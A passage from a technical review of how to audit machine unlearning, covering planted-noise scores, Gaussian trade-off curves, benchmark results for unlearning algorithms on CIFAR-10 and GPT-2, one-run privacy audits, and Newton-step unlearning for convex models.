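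The calculation works only if the auditor computes g at the clean input x. A gradient computed at the noisy input x + ξ would depend on ξ even for a retrained model, so the average score could differ from zero.

Training on the noisy input shifts the mean. For small noise, moving from x to x + ξ changes the loss by about g · ξ. Training reduces the loss at x + ξ, and if it reduces the loss more there than at x, g · ξ becomes negative.

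A linear model shows how this happens. Suppose the model predicts w · x and its loss is the squared error. One training step on the noisy input adds a multiple of x + ξ to the weights w, so w now contains a small multiple of ξ, and so does the input gradient g, which is a multiple of w. If the prediction was too low, the step adds a positive multiple of ξ to w, and g is a negative multiple of w. If the prediction was too high, both signs flip. In both cases g contains a negative multiple of ξ, provided the step doesn't overshoot the label.

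Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the shift as positive, but their measured averages are negative, as this argument predicts. The sign does not affect the trade-off curve, but it can matter for the test, because an unlearning algorithm that raises the loss on the forget set might turn the average positive.

The score is also the cosine of the angle between g and ξ, multiplied by ‖ξ‖/s, which is close to √d. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072, so √d is about 55, and an average score of −0.3 means an average cosine of about −0.005. If g pointed exactly along the noise, the score would be about 55. Pawelczyk and colleagues obtain √(d/2) for this case because they use a different normalisation. The copy's overlap with ξ adds up over all d entries, while chance overlaps mostly cancel, so larger inputs should make the test more powerful. Pawelczyk and colleagues checked this by training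 on images from 26 by 26 to 32 by 32 pixels and unlearning 1,000 of them. The score grew with image size, but the gains diminished.

### From scores to error rates

If the stored noise gives scores with distribution N(−μ, 1), telling them apart from scores drawn from N(0, 1) is the Gaussian problem from the first section. Its trade-off curve is G_μ, and the absolute value of the Gaussian Unlearning Score estimates μ.

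The auditor can also draw an empirical trade-off curve without assuming this shape. To do this, the auditor scores the unlearned model once with the stored noise and once with freshly drawn noise, then counts errors at each threshold. Scores for fresh noise on the unlearned model follow N(0, 1), as do scores for stored noise on a retrained model, so the auditor can use the former in place of retraining. This substitution doesn't work for ordinary records because, as Naderloui and colleagues showed with their two questions, comparing deleted examples with unused ones inside a single model is different from comparing that model with a retrained one.

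The error rates here are computed over noise vectors rather than models. The FPR is the share of noise vectors never used in training for which the test still detects a trace, and μ measures how well an observer can tell used noise from unused noise given the score of one input. This μ can be far smaller than the μ for telling the whole unlearned model from a retrained one.

Suppose the shift is 0.3. An observer who scores one input and allows an FPR of 1% sets the threshold at 2.326. The detection rate is then 1 − Φ(2.326 − 0.3), or about 2.1%. Random guessing would achieve 1%, so the score of one input provides almost no evidence.

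Now suppose the auditor has 500 deleted inputs with independent noise, and their average score is 0.3 away from zero. For a retrained model, the average of 500 scores has a standard error of 1/√500, or 0.0447, so the observed average is 6.7 standard errors from zero. A retrained model would produce an average at least this far from zero in fewer than one in ten billion audits, so the auditor has overwhelming evidence that the model still depends on the forget set.

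A single model can even provide an audit lower bound on μ for the deletion as a whole. Let Z be the average score divided by its standard error, so that Z follows N(0, 1) for a retrained model. Suppose the owner claims that, whatever noise the auditor draws, the trade-off curve between unlearned and retrained models never falls below G_μ. For every threshold t, the claim limits the probability that an unlearned model's Z exceeds t to 1 − Φ(t − μ). Averaging over draws of the noise cannot break this limit, because trade-off curves are convex. So Z exceeds μ + 1.96 with a probability of at most 2.5%, and the same holds for −Z. With 95% confidence, then,

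μ ≥ |Z| − 1.96.

In the example, this gives μ ≥ 4.7. The previous section's method would need about 400 models of each kind to support the same bound, even if its test made no errors. The bound applies to the removal of all 500 inputs together and doesn't measure how exposed any single input is. Pawelczyk and colleagues do not compute such a bound. They report the average score and the detection rates for single inputs.

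At a shift of about 0.4, estimating μ by counting detections at 1% FPR requires more than six times as many inputs as averaging the scores, because most scores lie far from the threshold and the count ignores their exact values. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe a two-sided test, which reports traces when the absolute value of I is large. At a shift of 0.3 and an FPR of 1%, this test would detect only 1.3% of inputs. The Gaussian curve they plot is for the stronger, one-sided test.

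### Two models and a close fit

For the image experiments, the researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 100 epochs (passes over the data) on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. For text, they trained a 355-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 for ten epochs to classify 25,000 IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. Because numerical noise can't be added directly to words, they added it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent each piece of text.

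In the main experiments, the noisy inputs made up 1.5% of the training data (750 images or 375 reviews), and further runs used 2% and 2.5%. The noise had a variance of 0.32 for images and 0.1 for text (standard deviations of about 0.57 and 0.32). Each unlearning algorithm could use up to 10% of the computation used for the original training, which was ten epochs for the image network and one for GPT-2. Pawelczyk and colleagues consider this generous, since a tenth of the computation needed to train a large model is still a lot. They usually averaged results over eight runs for images and five for text.

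They also trained models from scratch without the forget set to see how much unlearning reduced accuracy. For the noise test, however, they used a theoretical benchmark, a detection rate equal to the FPR, rather than measuring the rate on retrained models.

They examined the shape of the curve most closely for one image network. To make it unlearn the deleted data, they continued training it on the retain set with a little noise in each update. The table gives the distributions of its 750 scores. The last column follows from the averages and uses the standard error of 0.037 for 750 independent scores.

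| Noise and model | Average score | Standard deviation | Distance of average from zero, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise, before unlearning | 0.013 | 1.014 | 0.4 |
| Stored noise, before unlearning | −0.346 | 0.997 | 9.5 |
| Stored noise, after unlearning | −0.234 | 0.996 | 6.4 |

The standard deviations all agree with 1 to within sampling error, which is about 0.026. The empirical trade-off curves before and after unlearning lie very close to G₀.₃₄₆ and G₀.₂₃₄. The agreement is least certain at low FPRs, where the empirical curves depend on few images. At an FPR of 1%, the two Gaussian curves predict detection rates of 2.4% and 1.8%, or about 18 and 14 of the 750 images.

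Unlearning removed about a third of the shift. For a single image, a μ of 0.234 is small by Dong and colleagues' labels. For the deletion of all 750 images, the bound above gives μ ≥ 4.4, far beyond what they call basically non-private. Both numbers describe the same model, so a μ reported for this kind of audit is ambiguous without the number of inputs the test combines.

### Eight unlearning algorithms

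The version of the work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 covers eight algorithms. The researchers ran all of them as heuristics. Four use only the retain set:

- Gradient descent continues ordinary training on the retain set.
- Noisy gradient descent does the same but adds Gaussian noise to every update.
- CFk continues training only the last k layers of the network.
- EUk resets the last k layers and trains them again from scratch. For both EUk and CFk, k was 3.

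The other four also use the forget set:

- Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set.
- NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.
- SCRUB trains the model to match the original model's outputs on the retain set and to differ from them on the forget set.
- Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) does no further training. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the training data as a whole.

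The detailed results for the image network with 1.5% noisy inputs cover six of these. The last column is converted from the detection rate, assuming a Gaussian curve, and refers to a test on one image.

| Model | Test accuracy | Detection at 1% FPR | Implied μ for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 89.9% | 1.0% (theory) | 0 |
| Before unlearning | not listed | 2.8% | 0.42 |
| Gradient descent | 90.2% | 2.8% | 0.42 |
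| CFk | 90.2% | 2.7% | 0.40 |
| EUk | 88.8% | 2.6% | 0.38 |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% | 0.35 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% | 0.23 |
| Noisy gradient descent | 87.3% | 1.5% | 0.16 |

If each rate averages eight runs, its standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. The first three algorithms are then indistinguishable from no unlearning, and the evidence that NegGrad+ helped is weak. Gradient ascent clearly removed some of the dependence on the noise, but it lost 28 points of accuracy. Noisy gradient descent did best and lost fewer than three points. Its detection rate is about three standard errors above 1%, so it did not remove all of the dependence either.

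Noisy gradient descent improved with more computation. Its detection rate fell from 2.0% after six epochs to 1.7% after eight and 1.5% after ten, while EUk's stayed between 2.5% and 2.6%. The methods ranked much the same with larger forget sets.

SSD also failed on the image network at every setting the researchers tried. Stronger dampening eventually reduced accuracy while the test still identified a significant share of the forget set. Earlier studies found that SSD could remove poisons that work through a visible trigger pattern. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial.

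The text results are harder to interpret because the noise left a weaker trace. With 1.5% noisy reviews, the test detected 11.9% of them at an FPR of 10% before unlearning. After unlearning with gradient descent, noisy gradient descent, NegGrad+ or SCRUB, it detected between 11.7% and 12.1%. With only 375 reviews per run, these differences are too small to be meaningful.

With 2.5% noisy reviews the trace was clearer, with a rate of 14.3% before unlearning. Gradient descent and NegGrad+ left the rate unchanged. SCRUB reduced it to 13.0%, with accuracy falling to 81.8%, and noisy gradient descent reduced it to 11.0%, with accuracy falling to 81.4%. The retrained model's accuracy was 88.5%. If the 11.0% averages five runs, it is less than two standard errors above 10%, so it doesn't show whether any of the noise remained. The average score might have shown this, but the detailed comparison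 doesn't include it.

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that success on one task does not carry over to another. Gradient ascent, for instance, had some effect on the image network but no similar effect on GPT-2. The conclusion seems to hold for accuracy as well as forgetting, since noisy gradient descent reduced accuracy only slightly on images but much more on text.

### Other poisons and a possible explanation

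The same study tested two more damaging kinds of poison. Targeted poisons make the model misclassify test inputs the attacker chose, and no algorithm removed their effect as well as retraining did. Indiscriminate poisons reduce overall accuracy. With 750 of these in CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 81.7%. Ten epochs of gradient descent on the retain set raised it to 87.7%, and SCRUB raised it to 85.5%. But training from scratch for the same ten epochs gave 89.2%, so unlearning had no advantage over retraining. CFk and EUk lowered accuracy further, to 71.2% and 49.9%.

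These poisons are less convenient for an audit than planted noise, which gives a score for every deleted input. In 71.2% of the researchers' attempts on images, the targeted attack didn't work even before unlearning, so there was no effect for unlearning to remove.

An ordinary membership inference attack performed poorly on the same kind of network. For the image network with 1.5% of its training data to be deleted, the attack's trade-off curve lay on the diagonal at low FPRs even before unlearning. An auditor who checked only low FPRs would therefore have passed the model before it had unlearned any data.

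To explain the failures, Pawelczyk and colleagues studied linear models, for which they could compute the exact retrained weights. In one experiment, 1,000 indiscriminate poisons moved the weights about as far as 3,200 ordinary examples did, so unlearning the poisons required a larger change in the weights than unlearning the same number of ordinary examples. The gradients on the retain set were also almost perpendicular to the direction from the poisoned weights to the retrained ones, so further training on that set barely moved the weights in that direction.

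They did not run this experiment with planted Gaussian noise, but the same explanation is plausible for it. The retained images contain no information about ξ, so continued training on them has no particular tendency to remove a copy of ξ from the weights. This would fit the results for gradient descent and CFk, which barely changed the detection rate. Noisy gradient descent at least partly masks the copy with new noise.

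### What planted noise leaves untested

The test saves computation mainly because the auditor knows the null distribution in advance and so doesn't need the thousands of retrained models that the competition's full analysis required. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that their test takes about half a minute for ResNet-18 and one minute for GPT-2, compared with half an hour for targeted poisons on ResNet-18 and a week for indiscriminate ones. The auditor can make the noise without knowing the architecture or the learning algorithm, but needs access to the model's gradients to compute the score.

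A clear failure is strong evidence that the unlearning did not work, because a retrained model's score follows N(0, 1) whatever the network. A pass is much weaker evidence that it did work, for several reasons.

The test measures only dependence on ξ. If an unlearned model no longer depends on the noise but still retains information about the underlying photograph and its label, its gradient is independent of ξ and its scores are exactly N(0, 1), as they would be for a retrained model. The model's confidence on the photograph could still reveal that the photograph was in the training data. An algorithm could also overshoot, making the model perform worse on the deleted images than a retrained model would, without leaving any correlation between g and ξ.

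Even for the noise, the score measures only one form of influence, the alignment of the input gradient with ξ at the clean input. An observer with the full weights might find other traces of the noise, so a score that shows no influence does not put an upper bound on μ.

Planted noise may also behave differently from real records. It is random, so the model can't learn it from other examples and can only memorise it. An ordinary photograph shares features with many in the retain set, so a retrained model may do almost as well on it as the original did. An unusual photograph may leave a stronger trace than the noise. The experiments do not show how well the score predicts the exposure of either kind of photograph.

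The noise also has to leave a measurable trace before unlearning, or there is nothing to test. The result depends on the size of the noise, which the auditor chooses, so scores from studies with different noise sizes are not directly comparable. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) reuses the score in a study that includes noisy training. It sets the variance for CIFAR-10 to 0.062 because values below 0.32 suited its setup better.

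Finally, small shifts can add up without being detected. With 750 inputs, an average score of exactly zero doesn't rule out a shift of 0.07 per input. If every input had that shift and the scores were independent, a test combining all the scores would have a μ of about 2.

### One-run audits of differential privacy

Auditors of differential privacy also plant something random in the training data to avoid training thousands of models, since they then know how a model would score if it had learned nothing about what they planted. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), Steinke and colleagues flip a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether it enters the training data. After one training run, the auditor guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were excluded, and makes no guess about the rest. The number of correct guesses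 gives a lower bound on ε. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a design in which the auditor must instead guess which canary from each set of K entered training.

*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023) describes the method closest to planted noise. In federated learning, many participants send updates to a shared model. The auditor adds participants who send random directions, then measures the cosine between each direction and the final weights. If these directions had no effect on a model with d weights, the cosines would approximately follow N(0, 1/d), so the auditor again needs no control model. On a simple Gaussian mechanism with a true ε of 3, the method recovered 3.00 ± 0.46 with ten thousand dimensions and 3.00 ± 0.08 with ten million. These are estimates of ε at δ = 10⁻⁶, not audit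 lower bounds.

A one-run audit can also estimate μ instead of bounding ε directly, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) describes estimating μ as the tighter option. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that turning scores into yes-or-no guesses discards information. They instead add up the canary signals, show that the normalised sum is approximately Gaussian, and obtain tighter lower bounds from one run. In an unlearning audit, the average score has the same advantage over the detection rate.

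*UniAud* (2025) reports that one-run audits lose power as the number of canaries grows, partly because the canaries depend on one another. In an unlearning audit with planted noise, this dependence cannot cause false alarms, because a retrained model's scores are independent regardless of what the forget set contains. It could still weaken the trace of each input.

A one-run audit of differential privacy tests the learning algorithm, while Pawelczyk and colleagues test what remains after a second algorithm is run to remove the canaries. Both methods require the auditor to act before training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) compares such audits to randomised controlled trials and proposes an observational alternative for models already released, which has to correct for differences between data used in training and data that were not. An unlearning auditor faces the same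 difficulty when someone asks to delete ordinary records from a finished model, because nobody planted noise in them.

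## Checking whether a single Gaussian curve fits

No theorem determines the shape of the trade-off curve for deleting ordinary records from a neural network. Any measured point on the curve gives a value of μ, but that value may not describe the rest of the curve. An auditor can use a plot to check whether it does.

### A straight line on a normal scale

The auditor plots Φ⁻¹(detection rate) against Φ⁻¹(FPR) for every threshold. If the scores follow N(0, 1) for retrained models and N(μ, 1) for unlearned ones, a threshold t gives an FPR of Φ(−t) and a detection rate of Φ(μ − t), so

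Φ⁻¹(detection rate) = Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ.

The points lie on a straight line with slope 1 and intercept μ. Random guessing gives the parallel line through the origin.

The plot tests the shape of the trade-off curve, which can be Gaussian even when the histogram of scores is lopsided. For example, raw confidence and its logit give exactly the same points, although only the logit's histogram looks roughly like a bell curve.

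Unequal spreads change the slope. With means m_R and m_U and standard deviations s_R and s_U for retrained and unlearned models, a single threshold gives

Φ⁻¹(detection rate) = (m_U − m_R)/s_U + (s_R/s_U) · Φ⁻¹(FPR).

A slope above 1 means that the unlearned models' scores are less spread out. The line then crosses the guessing line, and the test does worse than guessing on one side of the crossing. The best test, the likelihood-ratio test, avoids this by using two thresholds, but its points no longer form a straight line. If the means are equal and the unlearned scores are half as spread out, it detects 2.0% of unlearned models at an FPR of 1%, 19.8% at 10% and 82.3% at 50%. The implied μ rises from 0.27 to 0.43 to 0.93, so no single μ describes the whole curve.

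On this plot, a Gaussian guarantee means that no test can produce a point above the line with slope 1 and intercept μ. Kuang and Xia require the guarantee to hold whether the retrained or the unlearned model is the null hypothesis, but the two requirements are equivalent because the Gaussian curve is symmetric.

Sampling error limits what the plot can show. With 1,000 retrained models, the standard error of Φ⁻¹(FPR) is about 0.05 at an FPR of 10% and 0.12 at 1%. At 0.1%, the point's position depends on a single model. Neighbouring points also share most of their data, so chance can bend a long stretch of the line. The auditor can estimate how large a bend to expect from chance by repeatedly drawing the same number of scores from N(0, 1) and N(μ, 1) and plotting them.

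### How pooling misleads

Many published curves come from pooling the scores of all deleted examples and applying one threshold to them. Suppose 1% of the deleted examples have μ = 4 and the rest have μ = 0. The pooled detection rate at threshold t is 0.99 · FPR + 0.01 · Φ(4 − t), which gives the following results.

| FPR | Pooled detection rate | μ implied by the pooled rate | Detection rate for the exposed examples |
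|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.05 | 99.7% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.26 | 95.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.92% | 0.73 | 81.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.62% | 1.22 | 61.1% |

An auditor who measures down to an FPR of 10% would report almost perfect unlearning, and one who measures down to 0.1% would report moderate protection. Neither result describes the exposed examples, which an observer can identify almost every time. The implied μ approaches 4 as the FPR shrinks, but it reaches 3 only at an FPR of about 10⁻¹⁵.

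Here the slope of the plot falls from about 0.8 between the first two rows to about 0.2 between the last two, which is a warning sign. Milder variation between images is harder to see. After unlearning, the planted-noise scores of the previous section fitted a Gaussian curve closely, with an average shift of 0.234 and a standard deviation of 0.996. If the shift had varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.3, the scores would have had a standard deviation of 1.04, less than two standard errors from the measured value. So the shift could have had a standard deviation larger than its average, and the scores would still have fitted closely.

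### How much exposure varies between examples

Hayes and colleagues measured this variation in 2024. They trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, and had each network unlearn 40 different random sets of 200 images from one class. They used half of the resulting 10,240 models as shadow models. For each of the 5,000 images in the class, their likelihood-ratio attack used 128 models that had unlearned the image and 128 that had never trained on it.

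Before unlearning, this per-image attack and a simpler one that used the same rule for every image were both right more than 78% of the time. The two best unlearning algorithms, SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, reduced the simpler attack's accuracy to below 55%. ℓ1-sparse unlearning continues training on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. Against both algorithms, the per-image attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the simpler attack's.

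For each image, they also took 100 models that had unlearned it and compared the attack's average estimate, before and after unlearning, of how likely the image was to have been in the training data. SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning lowered this estimate for most images, but every algorithm raised it for some. A single value therefore can't describe every image, although these estimates are not themselves values of μ or ε.

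The results also varied between models for the same image. For one image whose two score distributions were well separated, the attack gave the wrong answer for 10 of the 100 models that had unlearned it, even though the 100 models differed only in the order of their training batches. An auditor who tests one model could therefore miss an exposed image by chance.

This is partly because examples are forgotten at different speeds, while an unlearning algorithm stops for all of them at once. Hayes and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned the language model PaLM 2 on 1,300 texts and had it unlearn 100 of them. Random strings looked most like unseen text after two passes, then overshot and became easy to detect again. For texts containing personal information, the attack was still right nearly 80% of the time after ten passes. They then tried dropping each random string from unlearning once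 its probability had fallen to the level expected of a model that never saw it. The probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling anyway, probably because unlearning the others taught the model to give any random string a low probability, and the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time.

In 2025, Naderloui and colleagues sorted images by exposure before deleting them. Their framework, RULI, starts with an ordinary membership inference attack that uses 256 shadow models. The attack marked 627 of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images (2.5%) as highly memorised, compared with about 10% of CIFAR-100 images. The researchers then trained 90 more shadow models, so each image had about 30 in each role. RULI uses kernel density estimation instead of fitting a normal distribution. This method places a small bump at every observed score and adds the bumps together.

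The next table gives detection rates at an FPR of 1% for an outsider who sees only the unlearned model and tries to tell deleted images from images that model never trained on. These rates do not measure the trade-off curve against retrained models. GA+ raises the loss on the forget set and then fine-tunes on the retain set. In the last two columns, the forget set mixed highly memorised images with protected ones, which the first attack had not marked.

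| Unlearning algorithm | Random images | Protected images | Highly memorised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 1% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 0% | 8.5% |
| GA+ | 7% | 0% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 1.6% | 18.5% |

Each figure comes from a single run with roughly 200 deleted and 200 unused images per group, so an FPR of 1% allows only two false positives. Differences of a few points mean little, but those for GA+ and NegGrad+ are too large to be chance. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that when gradients are averaged over a batch, the protected images weaken the updates that the memorised ones need. Detection after SCRUB fell to 3% when they grouped images with similar memorisation into the same batches, which supports their explanation.

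High memorisation before unlearning does not always predict a large difference from retraining. On TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs, an evaluator correctly told SCRUB's output from a retrained model's 77% of the time for random images and 72% for highly memorised ones. An auditor who picks images by memorisation alone could miss the ones that unlearning changes most.

RULI's results for this comparison with retraining also allow a rough version of the straight-line check, because we can calculate μ from either the accuracy or the detection rate at 1% FPR. For ℓ1-sparse unlearning of random images from one class, the accuracy of 65.6% gives a μ of 0.80, assuming the attack used its best threshold, but the detection rate of 18.0% gives 1.41, so the pooled curve is clearly not Gaussian. For SCRUB, the two values are 0.78 and 0.85, close enough for one Gaussian curve, even though SCRUB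 leaves some images far more exposed than others.

### Tests that assume no shape

A poor Gaussian fit can also hide a difference between the unlearned and retrained scores of a single example. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case where the unlearned scores form two clusters, with almost the same overall mean and variance as the single cluster of retrained scores. The normal distributions fitted to the two sets of scores are then nearly identical, and the attack is right only about 58% of the time. With kernel density estimates instead, it is right nearly 80% of the time. If the trade-off curve were Gaussian, those accuracies would correspond to μ of about 0.4 and 1.7. For one real CIFAR-10 image with skewed scores, switching to kernel density estimates raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. That gain could be partly chance, but the constructed case shows that an unlearning algorithm can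 pass the Gaussian test while leaving a detectable trace of the example.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it assumes no shape for either. For a test with one threshold, it equals the largest gap between detection rate and FPR. In *Has Approximate Machine Unlearning been evaluated properly?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier audit that used this distance, and object that the audit treated the whole dataset as either remembered or forgotten. Pooling remains a problem even without the Gaussian assumption. In the example with 1% exposed records, the largest gap is less than 0.01, and detecting it reliably would take about 40,000 scores on each side.

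*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) compares models on several outputs at once. An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions by averaging a function of their likelihood ratio. The f-divergence most relevant to unlearning is the hockey-stick divergence, the smallest δ that satisfies the first inequality of the (ε, δ) guarantee at a chosen ε, so the test concerns δ rather than μ.

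The set of models whose likelihood ratio is at least e^ε determines this δ. To estimate that ratio without assuming a shape for it, Ribero and colleagues use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two models' outputs are. Roughly, the estimated ratio is high for a model that resembles the unlearned sample more than the retrained one. The test statistic is the share of unlearned models that fall in the estimated set, minus e^ε times the share of retrained models that do.

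The test shuffles the labels "unlearned" and "retrained" many times and recalculates the statistic each time, to judge whether the real value is larger than chance would produce. It rejects the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. If the distributions are identical, any overfitting affects the shuffled data as much as the real data, so the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size.

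The researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and deleted ten random images. They used simplified versions of four unlearning algorithms: fine-tuning on the retain set, pruning the neurons most active on the forget set, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), and training on randomly relabelled forget data before fine-tuning. They also retrained from scratch on the retain set in two other ways, with half as many epochs and with double the batch size. They produced 5,000 models with each procedure and divided them into ten groups of 500 so they could repeat every test ten times. The table shows how often each test rejected, including a three-sample test described below.

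| Procedure | Hockey-stick test, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick test, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| SSD | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining, half the epochs | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining, double batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |

### Differences that are not traces

Every unlearning algorithm differed from retraining at ε = 0, but so did both alternative forms of retraining, which had never used the deleted images. Ribero and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the usual definition of unlearning rather than in their test. The test correctly detects a difference between distributions, but the difference may have nothing to do with the deleted images.

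Allowing ε = 0.1 does not solve the problem, since the test still rejected retraining with half the epochs every time. It also creates two new difficulties. First, shuffling simulates identical distributions, so the 5% limit on false alarms is not guaranteed for distributions that differ by a permitted amount. Second, the test requires a hockey-stick divergence δ of exactly zero, but Gaussian noise gives a positive δ at every ε. Two models with μ = 0.1 are very hard to tell apart, yet their δ is about 0.009 at ε = 0.1, so the test would reject them given a large enough sample. An auditor of an algorithm that uses Gaussian noise should test whether δ exceeds a stated tolerance.

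As a remedy, they consider accepting an unlearned model if its distribution matches that of any retraining procedure, but they leave open how to construct such a test. The test might also accept too many models, because Thudi and colleagues argue that an unchanged model can have a plausible training history without the deleted record.

Their own solution is a three-sample test of whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models or to the original ones. It measures distance by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity within two samples with the average similarity between them. The null hypothesis is that the unlearned models are at least as close to the retrained models as to the originals. For large samples, the estimated difference between the two distances is approximately normal, which gives a p-value. The test accepted both alternative forms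 of retraining but only one unlearning algorithm, random labels. Ribero (2026) cautions in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* that ranking the algorithms would require more rigorous implementations.

Passing this test is only weak evidence of successful unlearning. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1, with retrained models centred at 0 and original models at 10. Unlearned models centred at 4.9 would pass, even though an observer could distinguish them from retrained models while keeping error rates below 1%. Models that overshot to −5 would also pass. A rejection can also be misleading, because fine-tuned models have had more training than the retrained ones and may resemble the originals partly for that reason.

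Auditors can exclude side effects more directly by matching the procedures, as *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* does with its empty forget set. RULI's outsider test has a similar control, which uses models that never trained on the image but did unlearn others. For ℓ1-sparse unlearning, the attack was right 81.1% of the time against plain retraining but only 54.4% with this control. The two figures may not cover exactly the same images, but most of the difference from retraining seems to be a side effect of the algorithm. With matched procedures, any remaining difference must come from the forget set, and the auditor can still measure its size with a trade-off curve.

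### When a Gaussian fit is enough

The choice of images can matter more than the choice of density estimate. Naderloui and colleagues compared their RULI attack with a reimplementation of the Gaussian attack of Hayes and colleagues, testing both on random images of one class and on highly memorised images. After SCRUB, the Gaussian attack's detection rate at 1% FPR was 1.1% for the random images and 8.6% for the memorised ones, while RULI's rates were 1.7% and 11.8%. After ℓ1-sparse unlearning, the Gaussian attack did slightly better than RULI on the memorised images, with 1.6% against 1.4%. The attacks also use different control models, so the differences between their results may not be due to the density estimates alone.

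A Gaussian fit is enough when the algorithm adds the same Gaussian noise to both kinds of model. It can also approximate other noise well, since Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions cites a proof that many noise-adding procedures approach a Gaussian curve as the number of dimensions grows. The proof does not cover the variation that random seeds cause in a neural network. With only a few dozen models per example, a two-parameter fit may still be better, because a kernel estimate can overfit the sample. A poor fit does not invalidate the lower bound on μ, as long as the auditor counts errors on fresh models.

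A non-parametric test is worth running when the line on the plot bends by more than sampling error, when an example's scores form clusters, or when the evidence lies in several outputs together. It matters most before an auditor passes an algorithm, because a badly fitting Gaussian score tends to make unlearning look better than it is. The extra work comes mainly from the number of models required. Ribero and colleagues used 500 of each kind for a single test, while RULI used about 30 per image. The computation also grows with the cube of the sample size, and the test repeats it for every shuffle and kernel setting. The test only assesses whether the distributions differ, so the auditor still needs the error rates to estimate μ.

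## Audits where the theory applies: convex models with added noise

For some simple models, the learning and unlearning algorithms guarantee that the trade-off curve is Gaussian, so an auditor doesn't have to check. The learning algorithm finds the exact minimum of a convex loss. The unlearning algorithm corrects the weights with one step of Newton's method and adds Gaussian noise. The auditor can then calculate μ from two sets of weights instead of estimating it from hundreds of models.

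### One Newton step and its error

The learning algorithm chooses the weights β that minimise

L(β) = ℓ(y₁, x₁·β) + … + ℓ(yₙ, xₙ·β) + λ r(β).

Here ℓ is the loss on one record with features x and label y, r is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common example is logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If ℓ is convex and r curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, L has a single lowest point, so a given dataset always produces the same weights, β̂.

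Deleting the forget set removes its terms from the sum. The remaining loss has a slightly different minimum, β̂_R, which is the retrained model. To get close to it without retraining, the unlearning algorithm replaces the remaining loss with a quadratic function that has the same slope and curvature at β̂, and jumps to the minimum of that function:

β_N = β̂ − H⁻¹g.

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the remaining loss at β̂. The gradient of the full loss is zero at β̂, so g is minus the sum of the deleted records' gradients. The algorithm then adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each weight.

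The retrained weights satisfy a nearly identical equation,

β̂_R = β̂ − H̄⁻¹g,

where H̄ is the average Hessian along the straight line from β̂ to β̂_R. The Newton step misses the retrained weights only because the curvature changes along that line. With squared loss and a ridge penalty, the curvature is the same everywhere, so H̄ = H and the step lands exactly on the retrained weights.

For the comparison, the auditor runs the same unlearning algorithm on the retrained model with an empty forget set. The gradient is already zero there, so the Newton step moves nothing and the output is β̂_R plus noise. The two distributions are now normal with the same spread, one centred on β_N and the other on β̂_R. By the formula from the first section,

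μ = ‖β_N − β̂_R‖ / σ.

An auditor with the data and the code can compute μ with only one retraining, and μ determines the whole trade-off curve. If the distance is 0.02 and σ is 0.04, μ is 0.5, and an observer who sees all the weights detects 12.6% of unlearned models at an FPR of 5%. With squared loss and a ridge penalty, the distance is 0, so μ is 0 however little noise the owner adds. The formula requires exact minima, so it doesn't hold if training stops early.

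### Which model to compare with

Published guarantees use different references. Sarmasarkar and colleagues give a general definition, which they trace to Guo and colleagues. It requires the unlearned model to be hard to distinguish from the output of some reference algorithm that uses only the retain set, but it does not specify that algorithm. In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) define it as the same unlearning algorithm applied to a retrained model with an empty forget set, as in the calculation above.

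If the owner claims only that some reference exists, the auditor may have no way to sample from it. Sarmasarkar and colleagues avoid this by comparing two models that unlearned different forget sets but share the same retain set. If each is within ε of the reference, they are within 2ε of each other, so the auditor has to halve the resulting lower bound. If δ is positive, this slack also grows to (1 + e^ε)δ, which soon becomes too large to be useful. Under a Gaussian guarantee, the same argument doubles μ but adds no slack.

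With the reference of Sekhari and colleagues, the auditor can run both sides of the comparison directly and doesn't lose this factor of two, but the owner has to accept noise on the retrained model as well. This kind of guarantee also doesn't limit how inaccurate both models may be. An algorithm that ignored the data and output pure noise would satisfy it with μ = 0, so a useful theorem also has to limit the loss of accuracy.

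### How much noise to add

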